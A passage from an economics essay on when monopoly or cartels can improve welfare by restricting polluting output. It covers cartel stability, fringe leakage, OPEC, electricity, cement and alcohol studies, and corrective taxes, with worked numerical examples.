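The argument for two instruments assumes one government with power over both taxes and competition. Chen and Karney note that an environmental regulator may have authority only over pollution. A competition authority can block or allow a merger but cannot tax pollution. If no tax exists and none is coming, the competition authority must choose between monopoly and untaxed competition, and the second-best case for monopoly applies once the harm exceeds 20 dollars.

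The second-best argument for monopoly weakens quickly if even a modest tax is possible. When the harm is 30 dollars per unit, competing firms that pay a tax of 20 sell 60 units, and total welfare is 1,200 dollars, the same as under monopoly. Any tax between 20 and 40 does better. For a harm of d dollars, where d is between 20 and 40, competition with any tax from 2d − 40 to 40 dollars is at least as good as monopoly. When the harm is higher, a tax of 40 matches monopoly because it makes competing firms charge the monopolist's price. So someone who defends a monopoly because the ideal tax is infeasible must also show that these imperfect taxes are infeasible.

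AI faces several of the obstacles that could put it in that position. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, but it is much harder to separate what AI uses from what, say, web search uses, and companies may move computation to places with lower taxes. A corrective tax also requires an estimate of the harm. A tax on electricity may be a fair charge for strain on the grid, but it is a crude one for the danger of what a model can do. Faivre and Cen reply that a government that doesn't know the harm can deliberately set the tax low and still collect revenue. If each unit does 30 dollars of harm, a tax of 10 dollars per unit on competing firms raises total welfare from 800 dollars to 1,050, which is still less than the 1,200 under monopoly.

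When pollution is hard to tax because it is not a market transaction, the government can sometimes tax something else. For such pollution, Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, pair a tax on one transaction with a subsidy to a cleaner one. In the factory example, a tax of 20 dollars on every unit, with a refund of 20 dollars for every unit made with a filter, has the same effect as a tax on smoke, and inspectors need only check the filters.

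Some obstacles to a tax also weaken the case for a monopoly. If a tax fails because some producers can hide or move abroad, those producers can undercut a single seller that raises its price.

### Profits that defend the restriction

When each unit causes 30 dollars of harm, breaking up the monopoly without taxing smoke lowers total welfare from 1,200 dollars to 800. A tax of 30 dollars per unit without a break-up lowers it to 937.50, while doing both raises it to 1,250. The monopolist can therefore oppose each reform in turn by correctly arguing that it would lower total welfare on its own, and welfare rises only if both pass together.

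The monopolist also has a strong motive to prevent reform. Reform would make society as a whole 50 dollars better off, but the owners would lose all 1,600 dollars of their profit. If they spent 400 dollars of that profit on lawyers and lobbyists, and the spending used up people's time rather than just transferring money, it would cancel the monopoly's 400-dollar advantage over untaxed competition.

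In 1975, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered an explanation for why governments so often limit quantities instead of taxing. As Yohe summarizes it in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, regulated firms prefer direct controls and have the means to press that preference on politicians. The factory example shows why they might prefer them, since free permits give the owners the same 1,600 dollars as a monopoly would. Firms can also have reason to lobby for taxes. In Chen and Karney's simulations, energy firms with market power earn more after an emission tax increase and less under a two-part instrument that cuts emissions by the same amount, although the two-part instrument does more for welfare.

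Lobbying can even push a tax too high. In the duopoly with one clean firm, the clean firm earns about 711 dollars without a tax. A smoke tax of 40 would drive out its rival and let it earn 1,600 as a monopolist, so it has reason to campaign for 40 even though the best tax is 28. Simpson suggests that officials can infer from a firm's support for a tax that the tax would hurt its rival more, but they should not let that firm choose the rate.

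## Cartels: cheating, outsiders and displaced production

A monopolist can cut output to 40 units on its own. Firms in a cartel have to agree on the cut and keep to it, and producers outside the cartel can sell more while the members sell less.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two firms make the factory's product and agree to sell 20 units each. The price is 60 dollars, and each firm earns 800 dollars. If one firm cheats and sells 30 units, the price falls to 50 dollars. The cheating firm earns 900 dollars and the other earns 600. If the agreement then collapses and they compete as in Cournot's model, each sells about 26.7 units and earns about 711 dollars.

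Cheating therefore brings in 100 dollars more at once and costs about 89 dollars in every later period. Whether it pays depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit earned one period from now. The later losses are worth about 89δ/(1 − δ) dollars today. If δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, they are worth at least 100 dollars, and the firm keeps to the agreement.

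This condition does not include the harm to the town. If each unit does 70 dollars of harm, the extra ten units lower total welfare by 350 dollars. If each does 10 dollars of harm, they raise it by 250 dollars. The cheat gains 100 dollars in both cases, so the agreement is equally hard to keep, and a cartel can collapse where society most needs it or last where it does the most damage.

The condition is easy to meet if firms notice cheating quickly. Two firms that discount future profit at 10 per cent a year would cheat only if they expected to go unnoticed for nearly seven years. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit and so less to lose by cheating. For n firms the discount factor must be at least (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 4/7 for three firms and 0.96 for a hundred. At the same 10 per cent rate, a hundred firms could sustain the cartel only if they detected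 cheating within about five months.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* (2012), a chapter of lecture notes on cartels that have no court to enforce their agreements, describes how firms too impatient to sustain the full monopoly restriction can agree on a smaller one. The gain from cheating shrinks as the agreed output gets closer to the competitive level, so two firms in the factory example with a discount factor of a quarter can hold total output at about 47 units. If the harm is 30 dollars a unit, this partial cartel gives total welfare of 1,246 dollars, compared with 1,200 under the full cartel and 1,244 with no agreement.

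Firms can also punish cheating more harshly. Suppose that after any cheating each firm must sell 33.3 units for one period, which lowers the price to 33.3 dollars, and then both return to the agreement. If a firm refuses to take part in the punishment, the punishment starts again. This threat deters both firms from cheating at any discount factor of 9/32 or more, well below 9/17. But during the punishment, the town suffers the smoke from about 67 units instead of 40.

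A cartel can end up in a price war even when no member cheats. If firms cannot see each other's sales, they cannot tell whether a price fell because demand was weak or because a rival cheated. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that a cartel may have to respond to both with a period of low prices, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

Levenstein (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels that had to retaliate against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse, perhaps partly because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. Cartels that planned how to compensate members when demand shifted lasted longer. Changes in a firm's own discount rate affected how long cartels lasted, as the theory predicts, but market interest rates did not.

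Cheating may nevertheless end fewer cartels than the theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed nineteen case studies and found that cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartel episodes, while the entry of new producers ended just over a third. In four broader samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounted for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns, but that category also includes quarrels over how to share the market. Many of the cartels in such samples are known only because they were prosecuted, so the figures may not describe cartels in general.

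The oil exporters in OPEC+, which joins OPEC with allies such as Russia, show both kinds of trouble. TASS's *OPEC+ May oil output falls 8.241 mln bpd below target, including voluntary cuts* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan exceeded its target by 1.162 million barrels a day in May 2026. The figure came from OPEC's monthly report, so the other members knew. War in the Gulf had pushed several of them far below their quotas, so they could hardly have punished Kazakhstan by raising output to lower the price.

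Iraq's dispute with the group is over its share. The group had planned to use a review of each member's production capacity to help set the next year's quotas, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. Iraq argued that its assessed capacity of 4.9 million barrels a day was too low and has warned that it may leave if its quota does not rise. The group put off the decision in November.

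### Producers who never joined

Outsiders, which economists call the fringe, are producers that have not joined the cartel. Suppose that the cartel's members can still make each unit for 20 dollars, and that outsiders have higher costs. Outsiders supply nothing at a price of 20 dollars and s more units for each dollar the price P rises above that. Their supply is therefore s(P − 20), where s measures how readily they expand.

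If the cartel sets a markup of m dollars, buyers want 80 − m units and outsiders supply sm of them. The cartel sells the remaining 80 − (1 + s)m. Its profit, m times that quantity, is highest when m = 40/(1 + s), so total output is 80 − 40/(1 + s).

| Response of outsiders (s) | Markup | Cartel's output | Outsiders' output | Total output | Leakage | Cartel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
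| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 1,600 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 800 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 75% | 400 |

In every row, the cartel's members cut their output from 80 units to 40. Leakage, the share of that cut that outsiders replace, equals s/(1 + s) in this model. When s is 3, outsiders replace 30 of the 40 units, so total output falls by only 10.

In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) modelled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and set the price. An outsider sells at the cartel's price but expands output until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for, so it always earns more than a member. They quote George Stigler's remark that a firm promoting a merger can expect from its rivals "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

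Still, not every cartel falls apart. A member that leaves adds to supply and lowers the price, and in a small industry it can lose more from the lower price than it gains by leaving. d'Aspremont and his co-authors proved that when the number of firms is finite, some group can always form a cartel that no firm wants to leave or join. That cartel may be tiny, though. In their worked example, it has three members whenever the industry has four or more firms. Three firms out of four raise the price by about 16 per cent, but three out of a hundred raise it by only about 0.02 per cent, which would bring the town almost no benefit.

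In that model members never lose by forming a cartel, because they can always set the competitive price. They can lose if the outsider chooses its own quantity, as in Cournot's model. In the factory example, three firms earn 400 dollars each. If two of them form a cartel and the third stays out, the pair earns 711 dollars in total, less than the 800 they earned before, and the third firm also earns 711. The two therefore have no reason to form a cartel unless the third joins.

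The United Arab Emirates became an outsider when it left OPEC and OPEC+ in May 2026. In September it pumped 470,000 barrels a day more than its quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures reported in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The state oil company disputes the data, and analysts disagree about the cause. One said that leaving had clearly helped. Another mainly credited the country's willingness to risk restarting exports during the war, which it might also have done as a member.

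### Where the harm goes

If outsiders pollute as much per unit as members, the damage to the town falls whenever total output falls. If outsiders pollute more per unit, the damage may not fall. Suppose s is 1 and each outsider's unit does 2d dollars of harm instead of d. The members' 40 units then do 40d dollars of harm, and the outsiders' 20 units do another 40d. The total is 80d, the same as under competition, although output has fallen by a quarter. When s is 3, the total is 100d, so the cartel has increased the harm.

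For each unit that members give up, the town avoids the harm of that unit but suffers the harm of the fraction of a unit that outsiders add, which is the leakage. Total harm therefore falls only if leakage is less than the cartel's harm per unit divided by the outsiders' harm per unit. If outsiders are twice as harmful per unit, leakage must be below one half. If they are half as harmful, the ratio is 2, and harm falls whatever the leakage. The same rule applies to AI developers that stay outside a pacing agreement, in which developers commit to slow down so that safety work can keep up.

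Leakage is easy to underestimate because buyers may turn to a different product. *Umbrella Effects* (Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe) shows that a cartel's price increase, if large, can divert sizable demand to sellers outside the market as a competition authority would define it, whether those sellers take the price as given or respond strategically. Counting the extra units sold by direct rivals therefore captures only part of the displaced harm.

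### Production at higher cost

A cartel also shifts some production to outsiders with higher costs. When s is 1, outsiders make 20 units at costs that rise from 20 dollars for the first to 40 for the last. The members could have made them for 20 dollars each, so society spends 200 dollars more than necessary on those units. This adds to the 200 dollars of value that buyers lose on the 20 units that nobody makes.

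Economists call this misallocated production, and for a long time they studied it less than the units left unsold. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, measured it for oil, where geology makes costs differ enormously. A barrel costs about 3 dollars to extract from Saudi Arabia's Ghawar field, about 12 from fields off Norway and about 24 from the Bakken shale in North Dakota. They estimated that the same world output would have cost over 100 billion dollars less to produce if OPEC's members had behaved as competing firms. Their method requires good cost data but no theory of how the cartel works. The estimate excludes any gain from burning less oil.

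In the factory example, if outsiders pollute as much per unit as members, the cartel raises total welfare by (d − 20) × 40/(1 + s) dollars compared with competition, once we subtract both losses from the harm avoided. At 30 dollars of harm, the gain is 400 dollars with no outsiders, 200 when s is 1 and 100 when s is 3. The threshold stays at 20 dollars because a cartel that faces outsiders charges less, which limits both the damage and the good it does.

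However, the rule that harm must exceed half the markup no longer holds. When s is 1, the markup is only 20 dollars, and harm must exceed all of it. Someone who applied the monopoly rule to that markup and harm of 15 dollars would approve a cartel that lowers welfare by 100 dollars. When s is 3, harm must be more than twice the markup.

Costs can rise inside the cartel too. Suppose a cartel with no outsiders has two members, one that makes the product for 20 dollars a unit and one that makes it for 30. Each gets a quota of 20 units because neither would accept less. The industry then spends 200 dollars more than if the cheaper firm made all 40. The cheaper firm could pay the other to stay idle, but the idle firm would have to trust that the payments would continue, and it could not sue for them if the cartel were illegal.

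### What an enforcer changes

A state can enforce the agreement when the members can't. If it fined a firm 100 dollars for each period of cheating, the agreement would hold however impatient the firms were. If it caught cheating only half the time, the fine would have to be 200 dollars.

The United States tried something close to this under the National Industrial Recovery Act. Between 1933 and 1935, industries wrote roughly 700 "codes of fair competition", which exempted them from antitrust law in return for higher wages and other concessions to workers. Levenstein and Suslow cite a study of steel in which producers under the code did not mistake an unexpected fall in demand for cheating. After the Supreme Court struck down the act, such falls led to periods of punishment, though the steelmakers kept cooperating.

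States have also kept outsiders away, using export tariffs to help a potash cartel and protection against cheap imports to help a citric acid cartel. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, with some help from state regulators, but there were too few barriers to entry and each attempt collapsed within a year or two. A cartel can also create its own barrier by pooling patents, as Levenstein and Suslow note in their dictionary entry *cartels*.

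The cartel benefits from protection against every outsider, but society may not. When s is 1, a ban on outsiders raises the cartel's profit from 800 dollars to 1,600. If outsiders pollute as much as members do, the ban raises total welfare only when the harm exceeds 20 dollars a unit. If they pollute twice as much, the threshold falls to 10 dollars. If their product is clean, the ban lowers welfare by 400 dollars, however harmful the members' own units are.

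Enforcing a cartel's agreement does not ensure that it sets the best output. With no outsiders, the members' 40 units are the best output only if each unit does 40 dollars of harm, as with a monopolist. With outsiders whom nobody can control, the best markup is the members' harm per unit minus leakage times the outsiders' harm per unit. When s is 1 and every unit does 30 dollars of harm, the best markup is 15 dollars, but the cartel's markup is 20. If the outsiders' harm rises to 60 dollars per unit while the members' stays at 30, the best markup is zero, and the cartel's is still 20. A state that knew these numbers could set the quota itself, and the cartel would then be a cap on output with free permits for its members.

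## What has been measured in oil, electricity, cement and alcohol

Nobody can observe the same market with and without market power in the same years, so to measure the Buchanan result, an economist has to estimate how much competing firms would have sold and the monetary value of the harm the extra output would have done. Researchers have done at least part of this for oil, electricity, cement and alcohol, and the oil studies are the most complete.

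### Fifty years of OPEC

In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, John Asker, Charlotte De Cannière and three co-authors estimate that market power in oil prevented 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021. That is about four years of the oil industry's current emissions. They value the avoided climate damage at $4,073 billion. The figures are the same in the paper's March 2025 version.

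To reach this result, the five economists had to simulate an oil industry without market power. They used data from Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy that covers virtually every oil field in the world. They divided each field's spending by its output to get a cost per barrel. For fields that have never produced, they used the oil price at which Rystad expects the field to break even. They then ranked all the barrels from cheapest to most expensive to get the supply that competing producers would offer.

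Demand was harder to estimate, because a high oil price can result from strong demand as well as scarce oil. The economists therefore relied on price changes caused by shifts in extraction costs. They found that each dollar off the price raises sales by about 70 million barrels a year. The world produced 29 billion barrels in 2012, so buyers respond only weakly.

In the simulation, producers take the price as given and work through the fields in order of cost. They usually extract no more than a tenth of a field's reserves in a year, and hold oil back only when they expect it to be worth more later. In 1980 the real price of oil was 94.90 dollars a barrel, and the simulated price was 11.10. Simulated output is higher than actual output in almost every year.

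The simulated industry is also a little cleaner per barrel. Burning the fuel accounts for about 82 per cent of a barrel's emissions, wherever the oil comes from, but emissions from extraction and refining vary. In total, a Saudi barrel leads to about 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a Canadian barrel to about 0.63. When OPEC holds back cheap oil, more expensive fields elsewhere replace some of it, and these tend to be dirtier. The economists put the benefit of burning less oil at 5,586 billion dollars and subtract 1,512 billion for the dirtier mix. They consider the subtraction a minimum because they had emissions data by country, not by field.

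The 67.7 billion tonnes reflects everything that kept output away from the competitive level, not only OPEC, because the simulated industry also has no wars, fuel subsidies or production taxes. The economists regard OPEC as the main distortion, but the war between Iran and Iraq also took oil off the market in the early 1980s. The timing of extraction matters too, because some of the oil still in the ground in 2021 will be burned later.

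### The losses on the other side

Market power also wasted money, and estimates of how much vary widely. The five economists compare their 4,073 billion dollars with 916 billion for the waste of producing oil from needlessly expensive fields. In *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker had put that waste, from all causes, at 744 billion dollars between 1970 and 2014, and attributed only 105 to 163 billion of it to market power.

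The larger cost is the deadweight loss on oil that nobody produced. Asker, in *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil*, puts the total cost of OPEC's market power from 1970 to 2014 at 5.7 trillion dollars, about 85 per cent of it from this loss. That total exceeds the 4.073 trillion of avoided damage, yet the five economists write that the climate benefit is substantially larger than all the other losses.

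The two totals may not be comparable, because the economists' 4,073 billion dollars is a present value, in which savings from later decades count for less, and Asker does not state whether he discounted the 5.7 trillion. Without discounting, 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would be worth nearly 17 trillion dollars at the economists' price of 250 dollars a tonne. The summary in NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC’s Collusive Behavior* (2025) gives the carbon price as about 60 dollars, which is 4,073 billion divided by 67.7 billion. If Asker discounted the loss in the same way, carbon dioxide would have to cost about 350 dollars a tonne for the benefit to cover it. If he did not discount it, the undiscounted benefit is about three times the loss.

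A rough check for 1980 supports the larger ratio. Market power raised the price of oil by about 84 dollars a barrel that year. If demand is linear, buyers valued the missing barrels at an average of 42 dollars more than the competitive price. At a carbon price of 250 dollars a tonne, a barrel does about 136 dollars of climate damage, so the damage avoided was larger than the buyers' loss. The same is true at any carbon price above about 77 dollars a tonne. The check leaves out the extra cost of pumping from more expensive fields and the chance that the missing barrels are burned later.

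### What the oil result owes to the carbon price

The avoided damage is proportional to the price put on a tonne of carbon dioxide. At 190 dollars, the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate, the avoided damage falls from 4,073 billion dollars to 3,095 billion. The sign of the whole welfare effect can also change, as in a newer model.

*When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows* (Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) models the oil market from now until the oil runs out. In the model, OPEC owns 1,238 billion barrels that cost 16 dollars each to extract, and other producers own 480 billion that cost 39 dollars each. A clean substitute is available in any quantity at 102.50 dollars for the energy in a barrel of oil. Producers eventually extract all the oil, so market power can change only how fast and in what order they extract it. Total welfare is the present value of welfare over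 the whole future.

Welfare is 123.6 trillion dollars with competing producers and 124.7 trillion on the best possible path. If OPEC acts as one seller and decides at the same time as producers outside OPEC, welfare drops to 118.2 trillion. Climate damage falls from 37.4 trillion to 33.5 trillion, below the 35.0 trillion on the best path, so the cartel conserves more oil than is optimal. OPEC's profit rises by about 9 trillion, and the outsiders' profit doubles to 16.4 trillion without their having to cut back.

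This seems to contradict *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, which also uses a price of 250 dollars a tonne. However, Benchekroun and his co-authors mean a tonne of carbon, which makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their price is only about 68 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Producers in the model pay nothing for their emissions, so they behave the same way whatever the carbon price is, and one can recalculate the results at other prices. Market power and competition yield equal welfare at roughly 160 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The next table gives the results at three prices, in trillions of dollars. The second column counts only avoided damage, over the past. The last two columns give the net effect on welfare compared with competition, over the whole future, and their lower two rows are scaled from the published figures.

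| Price per tonne of CO₂ | *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*: damage avoided, 1970–2021 | Benchekroun and colleagues: OPEC and outsiders decide together | Benchekroun and colleagues: OPEC moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 dollars | 1.1 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| 190 dollars | 3.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| 250 dollars | 4.1 | +5.0 | +3.5 |

In the last column, OPEC announces its plans before the outsiders decide but cannot commit to them. If it could, market power would break even at about 120 dollars. So at the prices the five economists use, welfare is higher under the cartel than under untaxed competition in both studies, but at 68 dollars it is not higher in the 2026 model.

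The result also depends on who belongs to the cartel. If it consists only of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and they move first, welfare is 123.4 trillion dollars even at 68 dollars a tonne, slightly above the 123.2 trillion under competition. If the three decide at the same time as everyone else, they earn less than under competition, and climate damage rises slightly because outsiders' dirtier oil is extracted sooner. Benchekroun and colleagues note that an earlier calibration by three of them found that, for OPEC as a whole, this shift to dirtier oil outweighed the benefit of slower extraction. In most of the estimates here, OPEC has been good for the climate, but the question is not settled.

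The studies' results differ partly because they use different figures for how demand responds to price. The 2026 model assumes that a 1 per cent rise in the oil price cuts sales by 0.55 per cent in the long run. The demand slope that the five economists estimated implies a cut of about 0.16 per cent. When buyers respond less to price, a cartel can raise the price a long way and lose few sales, so each dollar added to the price transfers more money from buyers and saves less oil.

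### How much of a cartel OPEC is

The five economists compared history with perfect competition and never modelled the cartel's decisions. De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, modelled those decisions for 1990 to 2019. In her model, OPEC's core members know that they can leave a barrel in the ground today and sell it later, and that selling more today lowers the price of every barrel they sell that day. Producers outside the cartel also plan ahead but take the price as given.

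Her key number measures how far the members act as one seller. It would be 0 if they ignored their effect on the price and 1 if they maximized their joint profit. She simulated thirty years of prices and output for a range of values, and 0.17 produced the results closest to the record. The number rose from about 0.16 in the early 1990s to 0.22 by the end of the period, and it was higher when demand was strong.

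In the factory example with no outsiders, a cartel that scored 0.17 would sell about 68 units at 32 dollars, much as six Cournot firms would. It would raise welfare compared with competition if each unit did more than about 6 dollars of harm, so the Buchanan condition would be easy to meet. But at 30 dollars of harm per unit, this cartel would add only 281 dollars to welfare, while a full monopoly would add 400.

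Even a weak cartel can move the oil price a lot, because buyers respond so little to price. But the estimate does little to explain why OPEC falls short. Wars, sanctions, quarrels over quotas and a wish to keep new producers out would all lower it, and De Cannière does not model the members' temptation to leave.

She also asked what carbon tax would suit such a market, assuming damage of 190 dollars a tonne that grows by 3 per cent a year. The best tax starts slightly lower than it would under competition, because OPEC already restricts output. If OPEC were a perfect cartel, the tax should start more than 70 per cent lower. The rule for taxing a polluting monopolist follows the same logic.

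The best tax then rises faster than the damage does, at 5.5 per cent a year for a perfect cartel. A rising tax makes waiting less profitable, so OPEC sells its cheap oil sooner and displaces expensive oil from elsewhere. In one of her simulations, a tax that starts at 50 dollars a tonne and rises by 5 per cent a year leaves 30.5 per cent less waste from needlessly expensive production than a flat tax of 50 dollars. A single tax can partly correct both distortions, though emissions rise for a while as producers hurry to sell. Oil owners also keep much of the money from the higher price, and the treasury collects considerably less than it would from competing producers.

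### Electricity: the same output from different plants

In the short run, electricity users hardly respond to the wholesale price, so when a generating company holds back power, other plants replace almost all of it. Leakage is therefore close to 100 per cent, and pollution falls only if the replacement plants are cleaner.

Suppose a coal plant makes power for 20 dollars per unit and does 30 dollars of harm per unit, while a gas plant makes it for 35 and does 10. If the coal plant's owner holds back 20 units to push up the price, the gas plant supplies them instead. Society spends 300 dollars more on production and avoids 400 dollars of harm, so it gains 100. If the gas plant did 20 dollars of harm per unit, society would lose 100. The markup does not affect these totals, because buyers use the same amount of power either way.

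Erin Mansur's 2007 study *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examined the wholesale electricity market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. The market was restructured in 1999, which gave generators more room to exercise market power, and new limits on air pollution took effect that year. Emissions fell substantially. Mansur found that the firms with market power cut theirs by about 20 per cent relative to other firms and to their own past.

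Some of that cut would have happened under competition, because the new rules and changing fuel prices altered which plants were cheapest to run. Mansur therefore estimated each plant's costs to work out which plants competing firms would have used. He attributed about two-thirds of the fall in pollution to the change in costs and the remaining third to market power.

Mansur measured pollution, not welfare, so his study does not show whether the cleaner air was worth the extra cost of running more expensive plants. The emissions were also covered by tradable permits, so a company that polluted less could sell its spare permits to a company elsewhere, leaving the region's total unchanged. In a 2013 study of the same market, *Prices versus Quantities*, he estimated that market power had substantially lowered the price of permits. He also found that the loss from imperfect competition would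 have been greater if regulators had used a tax instead of permits.

Retail electricity prices include another markup. According to *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell found that regulated prices in the United States can often exceed the full social cost of the last unit of electricity, including pollution. Where they do, people already buy too little electricity, and more market power would worsen the shortfall.

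### Cement: when the full carbon price does harm

Making a tonne of cement releases most of a tonne of carbon dioxide, much of it from the limestone. Cement is heavy and expensive to move over land, so a few plants supply each region. The industry is therefore a good test of Buchanan's warning about taxing polluters who already restrict their output.

Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan studied the US cement industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2016). They inferred the costs of producing, expanding, opening and closing plants from firms' past behavior. They then simulated how regional markets would develop under different carbon policies, with firms free to invest or leave. A carbon price can reduce competition as well as output, because the remaining firms face fewer rivals when plants close.

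Policies that charged cement firms for all their emissions lowered welfare compared with no carbon policy, for two reasons. Firms were already selling too little cement because of their market power, so part of the cut in output cost buyers more than it saved in damage. Plants near the coast also lost sales to foreign producers who paid no carbon price, so some of the emissions moved abroad.

Policies that refunded part of the emissions charge for each tonne produced did better, as did charging imports for their carbon. These policies could raise welfare when the damage from carbon was high. The refund subsidises output, while the emissions charge still rewards a plant for polluting less per tonne.

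The three economists compared policies with the concentrated industry in place. They did not ask whether society would be better off if many more firms made cement. Their result therefore supports Buchanan's warning about taxes more directly than it supports the claim that concentration can be good. The result also depends on how easily plants can clean up. Cement makers had few cheap ways to do so, and an industry with better ones would lose less output for each tonne of emissions avoided.

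### Alcohol: a cartel made by regulation

About a dozen American states have regulated alcohol wholesalers with a rule called post-and-hold. Each wholesaler must post its prices with the state and keep to them for a set period, typically a month. In Connecticut, wholesalers also get a few days to look at one another's prices and match the lowest.

The rule removes wholesalers' reason to cut prices. If two wholesalers sell the same vodka and one posts a lower price, the other matches it before any retailer can buy, so the first gains no customers and both earn less on every bottle. This eliminates the temptation to cheat that threatens other cartels, and the state enforces the rule.

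Defenders of such rules can argue that higher alcohol prices reduce drinking and the harm it does to other people. Christopher Conlon and Nirupama Rao tested that defence for spirits in Connecticut in *The Cost of Curbing Externalities with Market Power*, a 2023 working paper. They observed wholesalers' markups by matching the prices manufacturers charged wholesalers with the prices wholesalers charged retailers. They then estimated how buyers switch between brands and simulated replacing post-and-hold with taxes.

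For similar amounts of alcohol sold, post-and-hold left buyers substantially worse off than simple taxes did and raised less revenue for the state. This is because a seller with market power adds the largest markups to products whose buyers are least put off by a higher price, which tend to be premium brands. A bottle of expensive whisky contains about as much alcohol as a bottle of cheap whisky, so these markups steer people towards cheaper brands they like less without reducing the alcohol they drink.

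For example, suppose a premium brand and a cheap brand each cost 20 dollars a bottle to make and do the same harm per bottle. Demand is P = 100 − Q for the premium brand and P = 60 − Q for the cheap one. Sellers with market power over both brands charge 60 dollars for the premium brand and sell 40 bottles, and charge 40 dollars for the cheap one and sell 20. A tax of 30 dollars a bottle on competing sellers would also result in 60 bottles sold, but 50 would be premium and 10 cheap.

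| | Market power | Tax of 30 dollars a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Premium bottles sold | 40 | 50 |
| Cheap bottles sold | 20 | 10 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Profit | 2,000 | 0 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 1,800 |
| Total, before harm | 3,000 | 3,100 |

The harm is the same in both columns, so the tax is better by 100 dollars. A higher tax of about 35.50 dollars a bottle would leave buyers as well off as market power does and cut sales from 60 bottles to 49. When a market has several products, only the tax can easily be matched to the harm each one causes.

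People who prefer the cheap brand are worse off under the 30-dollar tax, paying 50 dollars instead of the 40 they pay under market power. If heavy drinkers favour cheap spirits, the tax may improve health more than the average implies, but it also falls harder on people with less money. Conlon and Rao's results cover one state and one kind of drink, and they rest on estimates of what buyers would do at prices the state has never had.

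### Market power against a tax

Of the four industries, only oil provides a direct test of whether market power can produce higher welfare than untaxed competition. It does if a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than roughly 160 dollars of damage, and otherwise it usually does not. In electricity, Mansur found that market power reduced pollution, as the argument requires, but he did not weigh that reduction against the cost.

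None of the studies found that market power does better than a well-set tax. In Connecticut, taxes clearly did better. In the oil model of Benchekroun and colleagues, competing producers who pay the full 250 dollars per tonne of carbon reach the best possible path, which no cartel does without a tax. In cement, a full carbon price lowers welfare, but a carbon price with a rebate for output helped.

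The most favourable result for market power comes when the tax is held below the harm. When the carbon tax in the oil model is 150 dollars instead of 250, a cartel that includes all of OPEC and moves first reaches 99.98 per cent of the best possible welfare, slightly more than competing producers reach under the same tax. The cartel's markup makes up for much of the missing tax. Below about 150 dollars, competition does better, because the cartel shares the market with outsiders whose oil costs more and pollutes more.

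Benchekroun and colleagues concede that a uniform worldwide carbon tax will be hard to introduce, so untaxed or undertaxed competition is a realistic comparison for oil. It is unrealistic for spirits, because Connecticut already taxes them and could raise the rate.

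## When harm depends on care as well as quantity

So far, the factory could spare the town only by selling less or by installing a filter that removed all the smoke. Most harm also depends on care, meaning effort that lowers the harm done by each unit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, illustrates the difference with driving. The miles someone drives are the level of activity, and how cautiously they drive each mile is the level of care. Market power reduces activity, but it gives a producer no reason to take more care.

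Let s now stand for the dollars a seller spends on care per unit, and let e(s) be the harm each unit causes at that level of care. Total harm is e(s)Q. A monopolist that restricts output lowers Q, but e(s) does not change unless s does.

Suppose that a unit produced with s dollars of care does e(s) = (20 − s)²/10 dollars of harm. Without care, each unit does 40 dollars of harm. The first dollar of care prevents 3.90 dollars of harm, and each further dollar prevents less. The 15th prevents 1.10 dollars and the 16th only 0.90, so the best level of care is 15 dollars a unit, which leaves 2.50 dollars of harm.

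| | Care per unit | Units sold | Total harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition without care | 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Monopoly without care | 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Monopoly, care required by law | 15 | 32.5 | 81 | 1,503 |
| Competition, care required by law | 15 | 65 | 162.50 | 1,950 |
| Best outcome | 15 | 62.5 | 156 | 1,953 |

Welfare under the monopoly is 800 dollars. That was the most the market could yield when harm was fixed at 40 dollars a unit, but it is well under half of what the market could yield with care. Once the law requires care, breaking up the monopoly raises welfare by about 447 dollars, because the remaining harm is far too small to justify the markup.

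Neither a competing firm nor the monopolist takes care voluntarily. A competing firm that spent 15 dollars a unit on care would have to charge 35 dollars while its rivals charged 20. The monopolist would still earn about 1,056 dollars if it took care, but that is 544 dollars less than it earns by taking none.

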